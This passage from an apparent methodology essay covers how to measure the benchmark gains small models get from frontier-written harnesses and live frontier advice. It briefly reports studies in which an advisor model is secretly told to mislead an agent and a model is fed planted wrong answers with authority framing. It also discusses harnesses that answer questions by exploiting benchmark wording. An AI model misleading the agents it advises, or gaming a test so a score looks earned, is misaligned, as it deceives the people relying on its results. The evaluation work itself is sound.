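All the harnesses so far were fixed before the run, and where they came from did not matter to the comparison. It matters a great deal in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which a team from Salesforce and the University of Illinois had strong models write harnesses for weaker ones. The team used four theory-of-mind benchmarks, which test whether a model can work out what a character believes, wants or will do. In the simplest of these, the answer depends on whether the character saw something change.

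The procedure had three stages:

1. A "builder" model started inside an existing coding agent with instructions, sample code for calling the small model, and 195 questions with their answers.
2. The builder wrote a harness, ran the small model on those questions, studied the errors and revised. The median was five rounds. The builder could use prompts, rules, worked examples or ordinary code, but had no internet access and had instructions not to hard-code the answers.
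3. A person ran the finished harness on the full set of 3,900 questions, and the builder gave no further help.

The full set appears to include the 195 practice questions, but 5% of the questions cannot account for gains of the size that followed. The score is the average of the accuracies on the four benchmarks. For GPT-5.4 mini as the small model, the main results were:

| Who wrote the harness | Score of GPT-5.4 mini |
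|---|---|
| Nobody (one plain prompt) | 0.488 |
| GPT-5.4 mini itself | 0.681 |
| Opus 4.7 at its highest effort setting | 0.856 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.875 |
| People, in an earlier project | 0.939 |

The figure for each of the three builder models is an average over six runs. The paper's abstract gives the rise as 0.49 to 0.91, but 0.912 is the best single run of 57. The average over all builders was 0.763, still well above the 0.619 that the larger GPT-5.4 scored with a plain prompt.

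Most designs would have left out the self-built harness. GPT-5.4 mini gained 19 points from a harness it wrote for itself using the same practice questions, and GPT-5.5's harnesses added another 19. So about half of the total gain came without a stronger model, from letting the small model build and adjust a harness using labelled examples. The split is rough because the self-built harnesses varied from 0.605 to 0.762 between runs. Most other builders' harnesses beat the small model's own, but those by Codex-5.3 and Grok-0.1 did not, averaging 0.675 and 0.563. Opus 4.7's harnesses scored 0.711 at the lowest effort setting and 0.856 at the highest.

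It is less clear that GPT-5.4 mini got better at the task. In the best run, code or fixed rules answered 86% of the questions without relying on the small model. In one of Opus's runs, the program Opus wrote answered a share that rounded to 100%, and the score was 0.879. On BigToM, the benchmark about whether a character saw a change, GPT-5.4 mini had scored 0.503 with the plain prompt, no better than chance. All six of GPT-5.5's harnesses scored 1.000, because a rule can find the answer from the wording of the questions. Code answered about 36% of questions on average on MuMA-ToM, which involves free-form dialogue, compared with 94% on BigToM.

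Qian and colleagues argue that exploiting such regularities isn't cheating, since finding them is part of a builder's skill. That is fair if the experiment measures the builder. An evaluator who wants to know what the small model can do needs the share of questions answered without that model as much as the score.

The stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash gained less from the same treatment. It scored 0.761 with a plain prompt and averaged 0.871 in harnesses by five builders, with BigToM accounting for 96% of the gain. Each builder also lowered its score on at least one benchmark. Rules that help a weak model can hinder one that already answers correctly, like the resets that Anthropic's engineers dropped for a newer model.

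### Help before the run and advice during it

GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.875 without asking for advice, so by definition this is a harness-only score. But a frontier model had already studied the test and written the procedure. Subtracting this score from an advised one would measure only what advice adds to that earlier help, and might lead someone to conclude wrongly that frontier access adds little.

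The workable boundary between harness and consultation is whether the frontier model responds to the run in progress. Any help it gives in response is live advice and has to be left out of the harness-only run, while work it finished before the run began counts as part of the harness, however clever that work was. Consultation uplift is then still the difference in score between the same harness with and without live advice, whoever wrote the harness. But the evaluator has to report who wrote it and what examples the writer had seen, because a harness written by a frontier model may already contain much of what an advisor would have offered.

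A file of hints that GPT-5.5 wrote last month is part of the harness, even if the small model looks something up in it halfway through a task. But when GLM-5.2 picked the best of Qwen's 32 attempts, it was giving live frontier help, because it was responding to work Qwen had just done. This is true even though GLM-5.2 gave no advice and the selection step might look like part of the harness. In a harness-only run, Qwen would have to choose the best attempt itself.

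Help that a frontier model builds into a harness needs its own control. In Qian and colleagues' design, the control is a harness that the small model writes with the same practice questions, coding tools and rules. The 19-point difference between the two harnesses' scores estimates what access to the frontier model added before the run. To measure the effects of both built-in help and live advice, an evaluator needs four runs, testing each harness with and without live advice. Qian and colleagues did not test live advice, so their results cannot show whether it would have added to GPT-5.5's harness or repeated what was already in it.

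Help built into a harness probably works best on large numbers of similar questions, and live advice on tasks that differ from one another, such as repairs to unfamiliar software, but a direct comparison would have to confirm this. A builder can encode only what it can foresee, and these builders had 195 solved examples of the kind of question the small model would face. Even so, the eight strongest harnesses averaged 70% on questions that nest characters' beliefs inside one another four levels deep. A live advisor sees the actual problem and the small model's attempt at it.

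When access to the frontier model ends, live advice stops, but a harness is a set of files that its owner can keep, copy and pass on. In this respect a harness resembles distillation, except that the gain is stored in readable code instead of the weights. The right baseline therefore depends on the question. To measure what a person would lose if a company cut off access today, the harness-only run should use the best harness that person could already have, including one that a frontier model wrote. The baseline harness must come from people or the small model itself if the goal is to measure what frontier models add in total.

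## Giving the harness-only run equal settings, tuning and compute

The harness-only run should match the advised run in everything except the advice. In practice, developers write a new prompt for the advised run, change its reasoning settings to save money and spend a few days improving it, then compare it with a harness-only run they have left unchanged. Any difference besides the advice biases the measured uplift, upward if it helps the advised run and downward if it helps the harness-only run.

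The safest procedure is to build the advised run first, copy it, and remove the advice from the copy. Sowietzki and colleagues came close to this by using the same models, workflow, task order and benchmark software in each condition, except where a method of scheduling advice needed something different. *ShiJianBench* (2026), which tests investment advisors on simulated investors, pairs each advised run with a run without advice that has the same market history, investor profile and initial simulator state.

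### The settings one by one

The evaluator can't copy the advised run's system prompt into the control unchanged, because it includes instructions to call a tool that the control lacks. If those instructions stay in, the control may waste turns on failed calls, which inflates the uplift. Deleting the whole block also inflates the uplift if the block contains general guidance, as Anthropic's coding prompt does. The evaluator should keep the general guidance, cut the instructions for calling the advisor, and change "consult before committing to an approach" to "re-examine the plan before committing to it", since a model can review its own plan without a frontier model. A review can also lower a small model's score, so the new wording is worth trying on practice tasks first.

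Both runs need the same tools apart from the advisor, and the small model has to be able to use them. In *kw-bench*, Salapa (2026) gave DeepSeek v4.1 Flash two hours in each of four harnesses to reconstruct five years of a company's sales-tax records. It scored 0.542 and 0.528 out of 1 in two harnesses built to work with any model, and zero in Claude Code and Codex, which AI laboratories built around their own models. Salapa attributes the gap partly to tools and defaults designed for the laboratory's own model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1.000 in Claude Code on the same task. These results come from a single task, so the sizes of the differences mean little. But if an evaluator measured DeepSeek's uplift in Claude Code, advice that only helped it use the unfamiliar tools would look like help with the tax work.

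The measured uplift can depend on reasoning settings. Claude models have an effort setting, which according to Anthropic affects how much a model thinks, uses tools, checks and revises. Anthropic reports that on coding tasks, Sonnet at medium effort with an Opus advisor performs about as well as Sonnet alone at its default effort, and costs less. The advisor therefore seems to help if the control also runs at medium effort, but shows almost no gain if the control runs at default effort. Both comparisons are accurate, but only the one at equal effort estimates the effect of advice.

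More reasoning doesn't always help, so it can be hard to guess which run a mismatch in reasoning settings favors. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite the harness around a smaller model, keeping edits that passed a test. On travel-planning tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached 0.459 out of 1 with thinking off. A second series of rewrites began from the resulting harness with thinking on, and the model scored only 0.266 at the start. It returned a usable plan in 47% of those runs, down from 91%.

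A turn limit penalises whichever setup needs more turns. When Tian and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter model on web-navigation tasks, 108 runs in the final harness returned no answer, and 77 of those had hit a cap of 40 calls. The evaluator should record how often each setup hits each limit and, if the rates differ, repeat the comparison with a looser limit.

Context limits determine how much of its own history a model can see. In the same web-navigation experiment, keeping the last two full pages in view instead of one raised the score on the practice tasks by 0.12, with no advisor. If only the advised run had that change, its measured uplift would be 0.12 too high. A bigger context window doesn't always help. A 4-billion-parameter model's travel-planning score went from 0.305 to 0.269 when the researchers doubled its window, though that drop is close to the measurement noise.

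"Retry" can mean repeating a failed request or restarting the task. If the evaluator restarts a whole run because the advisor was overloaded, the executor gets a second attempt that the control did not get. Anthropic's tool avoids this by letting the executor continue without advice after a failed call. Those runs should stay in the average for advised runs, because dropping them would make the advised and control averages cover different tasks.

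Web access can substitute for an advisor's knowledge. If neither run can search, the uplift includes the benefit of facts that the small model could have looked up. This uplift is right for users without web access but too high for users who have it. If only the advised run can search, the uplift also includes the value of searching. Both runs therefore need the same search tool and the same list of blocked sites, particularly when the solution is online, as Liu and Han found with bug fixes on GitHub.

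Stopping rules also need to match. If the executor must consult the advisor before finishing, it gets a final check that a control lacks when its run ends at the first claim of success. This inflates the uplift, and adding a final self-check to the control removes the mismatch. Time limits can instead reduce the uplift. The executor's output pauses while Anthropic's advisor works, so if the clock keeps running, the advised run has less time for the task.

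Both runs should also take place over the same period, preferably with their trials interleaved. Tian and colleagues found that the score of an unchanged configuration could differ by up to 0.05 from one night to another. If the control ran on Monday and the advised run on Tuesday, the advised run could therefore score 0.05 higher even if the advice didn't help.

### An audit of Anthropic's April 2026 results

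When Anthropic launched its advisor tool, it published the settings behind its scores in footnotes, so readers can check how closely the runs match. The advisor was Opus 4.6 in every case.

| Executor and benchmark | Settings the two runs shared | Difference besides the advisor | Change with the advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench Multilingual | High effort, command line, file editing | Thinking was adaptive without the advisor and off with it; only the advised run had the coding prompt | +2.7 points |
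| Sonnet 4.6, BrowseComp | Medium effort, thinking off, web search and page fetching | Only the advised run had the coding prompt | Higher score |
| Haiku 4.5, BrowseComp | Thinking off, web search and page fetching | None in the footnotes | +21.5 points |
| Sonnet 4.6, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Medium effort, thinking off, command line, file editing | None in the footnotes | Higher score |

SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 software problems in nine programming languages, and Anthropic averaged results over five trials. BestHub's *How Anthropic’s Advisor Strategy Boosts Sonnet Scores by 2.7% While Cutting Costs* gives Sonnet's score as 72.1% at $1.09 per task alone and 74.8% at $0.96 with the advisor. For a developer who was running Sonnet with adaptive thinking, which varies the amount of private reasoning by problem, this is evidence that the advised configuration is better and cheaper.

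It is much weaker evidence about advice, because three things changed at once. Ignoring interactions between them:

2.7 = effect of advice + effect of the coding prompt + effect of turning thinking off

Suppose that turning thinking off lowers Sonnet's score by 3 points and the prompt raises it by 1. Advice then adds 4.7 points, more than the published gain of 2.7. If turning thinking off has no effect on the score and the prompt adds 2.7 points, advice adds nothing. The published scores fit both cases. Turning thinking off may also account for some of the cost saving, since thinking uses tokens. A bigger budget cannot explain the gain, because the solo run cost more than the run with advice.

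The missing control is a run of Sonnet without the advisor, at high effort with thinking off, using the same tools and a coding prompt edited to suit. A further run with adaptive thinking and the advisor would show whether advice still helps when the model can reason at length.

Haiku's rise from 19.7% to 41.2% on BrowseComp comes from a much more closely matched comparison. Both runs covered 1,266 problems with thinking off and no coding prompt, so the solo run is nearly a harness-only run. A gain of 21.5 points over so many problems is too large to be chance. This result supports the claim that adding the advisor tool, with everything that comes with it, roughly doubled Haiku's score in this set-up.

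The comparison doesn't show what Haiku could have done alone with the same money. The advised run cost more than the solo run, and thinking was off in both, so Haiku alone couldn't spend the difference on extended reasoning. No control run gave Haiku thinking or more attempts, up to the cost of the advised run. There was also no run in which Haiku advised itself, so the 21.5 points include any benefit from stopping to consult. Neither run summarised old material when the conversation grew long, and a harness that did so might have helped Haiku on its own.

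Terminal-Bench is the best-matched comparison for Sonnet. Each of its 89 command-line tasks had the ordinary time limit, so if waiting for Opus used up some of that time, the result understates the value of advice. The prompts in Sonnet's BrowseComp comparison don't match. Anthropic gave the advised run its coding prompt, which is an odd choice for a web-research task.

Tian and colleagues apply a strict standard to a similar gap in their own data. GLM 5.3 scored 0.512 on their practice tasks in an improved harness, well above many of their other results, but nobody had run it without that harness. They therefore write that its harness gain is "not identified", which means the design cannot determine the gain however many trials the researchers add. They describe its lead over another model, Kimi K3, as a difference between models. Just as measuring the effect of the harness requires a run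 without it, measuring the effect of advice requires a harness-only run. By this standard, Anthropic's SWE-bench Multilingual scores do not identify the effect of advice.

### Equal tuning effort

Tuning means trying changes and keeping those that raise the score. Researchers usually tune the advised run more because it is the new system, so the measured uplift includes the benefit of the extra tuning. Martin reports that adjusting caching, instructions and effort in Claude applications can reduce costs without hurting performance, so an untuned harness-only run is probably worse or more expensive than it needs to be.

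The automated prompt search by Agrawal and colleagues shows how to tune a control. It used GEPA, a method in which a language model reads records of attempts and proposes better instructions. The researchers ran three searches for each executor and benchmark, each with up to 8,192 scored attempts. They picked the winning prompt on separate validation tasks and kept the test tasks out of the process. The executors were the stronger models in these tests, so the gains don't estimate how much a small model gains from consulting a frontier model, but the control design still applies.

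On BFCL-v3, the tuned prompt recovered more than a third of the gain Sonnet got from the trained advisor, but only about a sixth of Gemini's. Sonnet improved mainly on tasks in which the user had left out a necessary detail, where its score rose from 47.9% to 56.3%. It did not improve on the basic tasks. An evaluator therefore has to measure each time how much of a supposed advice effect a better prompt can reproduce, because the share depends on the model and the kind of task.

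Even this control did not have an equal budget. Training the advisor on BFCL-v3 took 200 updates of 64 attempts each, or 12,800 attempts per run, about 1.5 times as many as a prompt search. Agrawal and colleagues say they did not match the two methods for compute. A longer prompt search might have narrowed the gap.

Tuning a control on one benchmark can weaken it on others. Prompts tuned on BFCL-v3 lowered Gemini's average on four other benchmarks from 74.5% to 72.3%, and Sonnet's from 70.4% to 68.2%. With the trained advisor, Gemini averaged 77.2%, a gain of 2.7 points over its original prompt but 4.9 over the tuned one. An evaluator who changes benchmark should tune the control again on practice tasks from the new one, and keep the untuned control for comparison.

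Equal tuning effort can produce different prompts for the two systems. Anthropic found that a short reminder to consult the advisor raised pass rates by about 7 percentage points when Haiku was the executor, had no measurable effect with Sonnet, and slightly lowered results with Opus. A model with no advisor has no use for that reminder, but it might benefit from a different one. Two controls are therefore reasonable. One uses the same prompt without the references to the advisor, and estimates how much advice adds to a fixed set-up. The other is tuned separately, and compares the best advised system the developers could find with the best unadvised one. The separately tuned control is the better choice for a developer deciding whether to buy advice, provided both systems had the same number of tuning attempts on the same practice tasks.

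Picking the best of many candidates also exaggerates its score, because the winner is partly lucky. Tian and colleagues give an upper limit for the average exaggeration:

expected exaggeration ≤ s × √(2 ln K)

The researchers put the noise in a candidate's single-run score at 0.023. With that much noise, choosing the best of 10 to 30 candidates can exaggerate the winner's score by as much as 0.05 to 0.06 on average. Averaging four runs per candidate halves this. In one series, two winning edits scored 0.316 and 0.327 when chosen but 0.282 and 0.288 when the researchers measured the same harnesses again. If the advised prompt is the best of 30 and the control had a single version, several points of uplift may be luck. Rerunning both final versions on tasks not used in the tuning removes this error.

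### Equal resources

An advised run uses compute from two models, so the evaluator has to decide how much the control may use. If both runs have the same token budget, the advised run can still use more compute, because in Anthropic's system the advisor's tokens don't count toward the executor's budget.

Suppose the small model costs $2 per million tokens and the advisor $10, ignoring the usual difference between input and output prices. In the advised run, the small model uses 200,000 tokens and the advisor 40,000, so each costs $0.40 and the run costs $0.80. The small model works for 10 minutes and waits another 3 for advice. The run's success rate is 52%. The table gives three ways to match the control to this run, with invented scores.

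| What the control matches | Small-model tokens | Cost | Time | Success rate | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor tokens | 200,000 | $0.40 | 10 min | 35% | 17 points |
| Elapsed time | 260,000 | $0.52 | 13 min | 38% | 14 points |
| Total money | 400,000 | $0.80 | 20 min | 42% | 10 points |

Matching only executor tokens leaves out the advisor's compute. It can also be unfair to the control when advice shortens the task. If the advised executor needed only 150,000 tokens, a control with the same limit would have to stop before finishing some tasks it could have solved.

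Matching the runs by dollar cost counts the advisor's work, but at a price that a company sets. If the advisor's price fell by half, the advised run would cost $0.60, and that amount would buy the control only 300,000 tokens. The measured uplift would probably rise even though neither model had changed. A small model running on someone's own computer may not have a price per token. UT Austin lecture slides on cost recommend dividing the total cost by the number of accepted results, because dollars per request also hide rejected results and repeated attempts.

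Elapsed time depends on hardware and server load, and it does not limit parallel work. Ten copies of the small model running in parallel would finish within the 13 minutes and cost $4.00. Matching total tokens does not solve the problem either, because a large model needs far more computation per token than a small one.

No matching rule is neutral, so the evaluator should match the runs on the resource that is scarce for the user and report the others. The control's budget should then include the advisor's share. In the example, the $0.40 paid for advice could have bought the control longer reasoning, more turns or a second attempt. If the control's budget leaves out that share, the uplift includes any gain that extra computation alone would have produced.

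The extra money is a limit that the control need not reach, because more reasoning or another review sometimes lowers the score. The evaluator can use practice tasks to compare several ways of spending it, then fix the best one before running the test. When the control makes two attempts, the small model or an ordinary program has to choose which one to submit. Counting the task as solved if either attempt passes would wrongly assume that the control can always pick out a passing attempt.

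Giving the control more resources can shrink the measured gain considerably. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, the finance agent scored 3.7 points higher with advice than the ordinary control, but its high-effort configuration scored 56.0% without advice, only 0.6 points below the advised run. That configuration cost 59% more than the advised run and also had better tools and context management, so it is not a matched control either. The two unadvised settings cost $0.93 and $1.81 per query. Linear interpolation between them gives a score of about 53.6% at the advised run's cost of $1.14, which would leave a gain of 3.0 points. This estimate is rough because scores seldom rise linearly with spending.

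### What a report should disclose

Anthropic's footnotes cover effort, thinking, tools, prompts and the number of trials, which is enough to find the mismatches above. They do not give the turn limits or say how much tuning went into each run. A reader who wants to judge an uplift figure needs the following for every run, including the control:

- the exact version of each model, with its thinking, effort and sampling settings
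- the full system prompt and tool list, with the differences between runs marked
- the limits on turns, context, output and time, the share of runs that reached each limit, and whether waiting for the advisor counted toward the time limit
- the rules for retries and for excluding failed runs, and the number of advisor calls that returned an error
- web access, blocked sites and the dates of the runs
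- what ended a run, including any final check
- how many prompts or harness versions the developers tried, on which tasks, and whether they measured the final version afresh
- the executor's and the advisor's tokens separately, the total cost at stated prices, and the elapsed time
- which resource the control matched, and what it was allowed to buy with the advisor's share

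## Stand-in advisors that test whether the frontier model's advice matters

Even a well-matched harness-only run has no advisor that replies. A reply adds a pause and extra text, which could change the small model's score regardless of what the advice is. To test this, the evaluator can let the small model keep consulting an advisor and change only the content of the replies.

Few studies use stand-in advisors to test whether the frontier model's advice matters. Sowietzki and colleagues compared their controller with ten other set-ups, including one that consults at random moments, but any advice the executor received came from the stronger model.

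The table lists five stand-ins and an opposite control, in which the advisor already has the correct solution. The fourth column gives the explanation that we can rule out if frontier advice clearly beats the stand-in. In the last row, we can rule it out if the score rises.

| Control | Advisor's input | What the executor receives | Explanation it rules out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
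| Deleted advice | The normal request | The same transcript without the advice | The pause or the earlier transcript produced the gain | The executor takes the blank for an error, or later text repeats the advice |
| Filler | Only the length of the real advice | Text of that length with no information | Any extra text would have helped | The text distracts the executor or prompts it to think harder |
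| Generic advice | The type of task | Fixed tips on good practice | A better prompt would have helped as much | The tips don't suit the task |
| Donor advice | A different task | Real frontier advice on that task | The tone and format of frontier advice produced the gain | The executor follows it into error, or the two tasks overlap |
| Same-model advice | The current transcript | Advice from a copy of the small model | Pausing to review the work produced the gain | The copy gives harmful advice |
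| Known solution | The current transcript and the correct solution | Advice based on that solution | The executor cannot use help | The advisor hands over the answer |

### Keeping the channel fixed

The stand-in's text has to appear in the same place as the real advice, with the same label and a similar tone. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) measured how much these details matter by planting a wrong answer in the prompt of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, as it answered multiple-choice questions. On questions that the model otherwise almost never missed, a bare note naming the wrong option led to an error rate of 10.9% when placed in the system message and 21.7% when placed just before the model's answer. When the note included a false argument, the pattern reversed, and the note did the most harm before the question.

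Attributing the note to an authority instead of another participant raised errors by about 10 points without the argument and about 25 with it. An assertive tone had effects of similar size. These results come from giving one model deliberately false claims, so they don't predict how much a label changes the value of honest advice. They still show why an evaluator shouldn't call the frontier model "a senior expert" and the stand-in "another agent".

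The number of consultations can also differ between conditions. An executor that gets a useless first reply may stop consulting the advisor, so the evaluator should count the calls in every condition.

### Deleted advice and filler

Deleting the advice from a transcript measures the effect of the rest of the transcript. In a second experiment, Ni used questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time, and looked at those it had first got right. A wrong note alone led to errors on 27.6% of them. When a worked solution for a different wrong option came before the note, the error rate was 37.6%, as if the solution had made the model easier to mislead.

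The deleted-advice control removes this impression. For each transcript,

effect of the note = error rate with the note − error rate with the note deleted

The note's effect is 22.4 points (27.6 − 5.2) with nothing before it and 19.6 points (37.6 − 18.0) with the planted solution before it. The planted solution caused errors by itself but did not detectably change the note's effect.

For an agent, the evaluator can save the run at the moment of consultation and continue it twice, once with the advice and once without, so that everything before the consultation is identical. Removing the advice from a finished run isn't enough, because the executor's later messages may repeat the plan it received. The evaluator also needs to choose the reply in the run without advice carefully, since an empty reply may look like a failed call and "no comments" may look like approval.

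Filler gives the model extra text without information. Ni's filler repeated sentences such as "Let me take a moment before deciding" to match the length of the model's first answer. It had no detectable effect on how far the model followed the wrong note on the harder questions, but on the easier ones it raised errors under the false argument by 3.9 points (95% interval 1.3 to 6.7).

Another filler, everyday sentences about soup and gardening, instead lowered the error rate by 4 to 7 points when it followed the wrong note, perhaps because it diluted the false claim. These effects also depend on planted answers, and the same text might dilute good advice. An evaluator who tries two unrelated fillers can at least see how much the result depends on the choice of filler.

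### Generic and donor advice

Replacing the frontier model's advice with generic tips tests whether the executor only needed a reminder of good practice. The tips must be the same for every task, and the evaluator should report who wrote them, since tips written by a frontier model still give the executor that model's help, only in advance.

*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* found that generic advice can be useless on one task and very valuable on another. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a small Qwen3-4B executor often failed to select the required size or colour. Telling the executor to inspect all the option buttons and click every required one did not help. Naming the exact buttons raised its score on validation tasks by 8.9 points on a 100-point scale. But the shopping instruction already contained the sizes and colours, and a simple text-matching program could have found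 them there. Advice that beats generic tips is therefore specific, but producing it may not have required a frontier model.

The gain from advice on financial research questions came from general instructions. A model that had seen the graded answers chose which instructions to give for each question from a fixed list of 103. The executor met 69.3% of the essential criteria with the full advice, 62.6% when the instructions were left out, and 63.0% with no advice. This executor was a strong production agent, so its gain can't be used to estimate how much a small model would gain. A useful control would be to pick instructions at random from the same list, to test whether choosing the right ones mattered.

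Donor advice is real frontier advice written for another task, so it is fluent and confident but addresses the wrong problem. Agrawal and colleagues prefer a donor from the same category of task, then one from a similar stage of the interaction, then one of similar length. An evaluator should also exclude tasks that share a codebase or a fact with the current one, because advice from those tasks might help.

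The donor advice in that study never reached the executor. The researchers used it to set a threshold while training an advisor. They took a recorded response by the executor and calculated how much a piece of advice changed the probability that the advisor model gave to each token of that response:

c = (1/T) Σ [log p(token | advice included) − log p(token | advice omitted)]

Here T is the number of tokens in the response. They repeated the calculation with donor advice and set a threshold at the 95th percentile of the absolute values of the donor scores. When a review of a failed run flagged a piece of real advice, they trained on the correction only if the real advice scored above that threshold.

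This shows how to match donors but does not estimate how donor advice affects success rates. The executors were also strong models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An evaluator whose small model has open weights could calculate c from the executor's own probabilities, as a check that takes little compute. If real advice changes the prediction no more than advice for another task does, the executor probably makes little use of it.

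### Same-model advice

If an evaluator can run only one stand-in, a copy of the small model is the most informative choice because its advice is about the task.

Agrawal and colleagues tested two advisors that they had not trained, the executor's own model and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Both received the same information and could advise before every response or decline. On tool-use tasks in which the user had left out a necessary detail, Sonnet's success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.1% when a copy of itself advised it, higher than the 59.2% it reached with the advisor the researchers had trained. This suggests that a second look by the same model can be enough to notice a missing detail.

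The benefit did not extend to every task. On four other benchmarks, advice from a copy of the same model changed Sonnet's average score from 70.4% to 70.8% and Gemini's from 74.5% to 74.1%. Advice from the untrained Qwen3-8B lowered those averages to 67.2% and 72.1%, and it cut Sonnet's success on airline customer-service tasks from 87.3% to 77.3%, so a weaker advisor is a poor substitute for a copy of the executor.

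None of these figures predicts how much a small model gains from consulting a copy of itself. A strong executor gets advice from an equally strong copy and may be better at rejecting bad suggestions. A small model's copy may share its blind spots and confidently give it wrong advice.

### When the stand-in does harm

Suppose the small model scores 35% in the harness-only run, 52% with frontier advice and 28% with donor advice. Frontier advice beats donor advice by 24 points but beats the harness-only run by only 17. The other 7 points come from the donor advice making the small model worse, so an evaluator who reported a 24-point gain would be counting that harm as a benefit of the frontier model.

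How much an untrained advisor hurts varies by task. It lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on tax calculations, but the same approach made almost no difference when Asawa and colleagues tried it on translation from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers. GPT-4o mini scored 33.1 alone and 33.2 with untrained advice on a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Training the advisor raised the score to 45.8.

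The harness-only run should therefore stay in the comparison whatever stand-ins the evaluator adds. It is better to choose the main control before seeing the scores. Subtracting the highest score from several noisy controls makes the uplift too low, because that score is partly luck.

### Separating guidance from answers

Frontier advice can beat every stand-in because it contains the answer, in which case the small model may have done little more than copy.

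One check is to give the frontier model the task statement alone, with no transcript, and ask it for the answer. Suppose it answers 40 of 100 questions correctly this way, and consultation adds 17 successes, 14 of them on those 40 questions. The uplift is then 35 percentage points on questions the advisor can answer outright (14/40) and 5 points on the rest (3/60). The check should include several attempts per question, since one lucky answer would put a question in the wrong group. Haiku's gain on BrowseComp still lacks this check, which would require Opus 4.6 to answer the same questions without search.

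The split shows where the advisor could have supplied the 14 answers, but it doesn't prove that the advisor did so. To find out whether the advisor needed the small model's work, the evaluator can also have it advise from the task statement alone. If this advice helps as much as advice based on the full transcript, reading the transcript added little.

The evaluator can also restrict what the advisor may return. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, a model that could see the correct answers wrote the advisor's training examples, so the risk of leakage was high. The model could therefore only choose from fixed lists. Every instruction on the lists had to apply to many inputs and could not contain a name, date or value. The executor received the standard wording of each choice, so the model could not write the answer into the advice.

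A limit this strict also blocks legitimate guidance, such as the exact button names on WebShop. A looser rule might allow free text but forbid finished code and final values, with a program to remove any passage that matches the answer key. Comparing results with restricted and unrestricted advice then gives a rough measure of how much of the gain depends on the forbidden content.

Finally, the evaluator can count how often the submitted answer first appears in the advice. If the answer appears earlier in the transcript, the small model may have found it before consulting, and the advisor may only have confirmed it. A text search is usually enough for names, dates and numbers. For code, the evaluator can count the changed lines that appear in the advice and nowhere earlier in the transcript.

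Wrong answers are useful evidence of copying, since two models can reach the right answer separately but are less likely to make the same mistake. In Ni's first experiment, 98% of the wrong answers after a bare wrong note were the option the note named. This figure slightly overstates copying, because Ni planted the wrong option the model was already most likely to choose.

### An advisor that knows the solution

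If frontier advice adds little, either the advice is poor or the small model can't use it. Giving the advisor the correct solution helps distinguish these cases. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky et al., 2026) used this design to study whether agents can tell good advice from bad.

1. The agent receives a task, such as choosing which of four proposed code changes safely repairs a fault.
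2. The advisor, GPT-5, sees the same information and also the best choice.
3. A hidden instruction tells the advisor either to help or to mislead.
4. The agent reads the message as a suggestion from an outside advisor and decides what to do.

Six models attempted the tasks with each kind of advice and with none. Helpful advice raised the success rate by an average of 19.9 points, to 91.1%, while malicious advice lowered it by 40.6 points. Qwen3.8-27B gained the most from helpful advice, 28.3 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 3.3.

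The effect sizes mean little for small models on long tasks. Most of the executors were strong, there were only 24 tasks, and in most of them the advisor could give away the answer by naming one of four options. The comparison run had no advisor, so the gain also includes any effect of receiving a message. The design can be reused, including the malicious advisor, which checks that the executor is reading the advice. If neither correct nor deliberately wrong advice changes the score, the advice channel may not be working.

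Testing the executor with an advisor that knows the solution shows how much help the executor can use. Suppose the executor scores 35% in the harness-only run, 52% with frontier advice, and 75% with the solution-knowing advisor. Frontier advice then provides 17 of the 40 percentage points that the executor could gain from advice. If the executor scored only 54% with the solution-knowing advisor, the same 17 points would be nearly all it could gain, and a better advisor would hardly help.

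Such a reference score has to come from a fresh run. On questions that require a database query, *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* ran Qwen3-4B under nine strategies and picked the best one for each question after grading. The recorded results suggested a gain of 20.1 points, but running the chosen strategies again gave 11.3. Much of the difference is probably luck in picking the best of nine. The trained advisor achieved a gain of 3.1 points, about 27% of the gain in the second run.

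The solution-knowing advisor needs two versions. One may reveal the answer, which tests whether the small model can carry out a solution it has been given. The other has the same limits as the frontier advisor, which tests whether the small model can work from guidance. Both should explain their reasons. When Ni's model could see its own wrong solution, it corrected 23.3% of the errors after a note with only the correct answer and 71.4% after a note with an explanation.

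Even perfect advice can fail if the executor doesn't follow it. When Robinson and colleagues added a warning that the advice might be manipulative, success with helpful advice fell by an average of 15.6 points. A low score with the advisor that has the solution may therefore reflect the prompt's wording as well as the model's limits. The evaluator should read some failed runs before deciding on the cause.

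## Access to advice, timing of requests and use of the answers

An executor with access to an advisor may never call it, or may call it and ignore the reply. The success rate of an advised configuration averages over all runs, including these, so it measures the effect of making advice available, which can be much smaller than the effect of consulting the advisor.

### Access and use

Suppose the small model succeeds in 35% of harness-only runs and 47% of runs with access to an advisor, and that it consults the advisor in 60% of the runs with access. The effect of access is 12 percentage points, averaged over all runs with access, including the 40% in which the small model did not consult the advisor. Medical researchers call this an "intention to treat" comparison because it counts every patient offered the drug, whether or not they took it.

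The 12 points are a weighted average of what access does in the two groups of runs:

effect of access = (share that consults × effect in those runs) + (share that does not × effect in those runs)

If access has no effect on runs without a consultation, the second term is zero and the effect among users is 12 / 0.60 = 20 points. But access can change a run even if the executor never consults the advisor, because the prompt contains the advisor tool's description and the instructions about it from the start. If that text raises the success rate of runs without a consultation by 3 points, the effect among users is (12 − 0.4 × 3) / 0.6 = 18 points. If it lowers that rate by 3 points, the effect among users is 22 points.

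An evaluator can make the assumption true by using a control that keeps the advisor tool and all its instructions but answers every call with a short note that no advice is available. The two set-ups are identical until the first reply arrives, so runs in which the executor never calls the advisor have the same expected success rate in both. The control also records which runs included a call, so the evaluator can compare these directly with the runs in which the executor called the advisor and got advice. However, the refused calls use up some of the executor's turns, so this control can't replace the ordinary harness-only run.

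A developer deciding whether to switch the advisor on needs the 12-point figure, and someone trying to improve the system also needs the 20-point figure. If a consultation adds 20 points but the executor asks in only one run in ten, access adds 2 points on average. In that case, getting the executor to ask more often may help more than a better advisor would. This also needs a test, because the extra consultations could add less than the ones the executor already makes.

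### Why the runs that asked look worse

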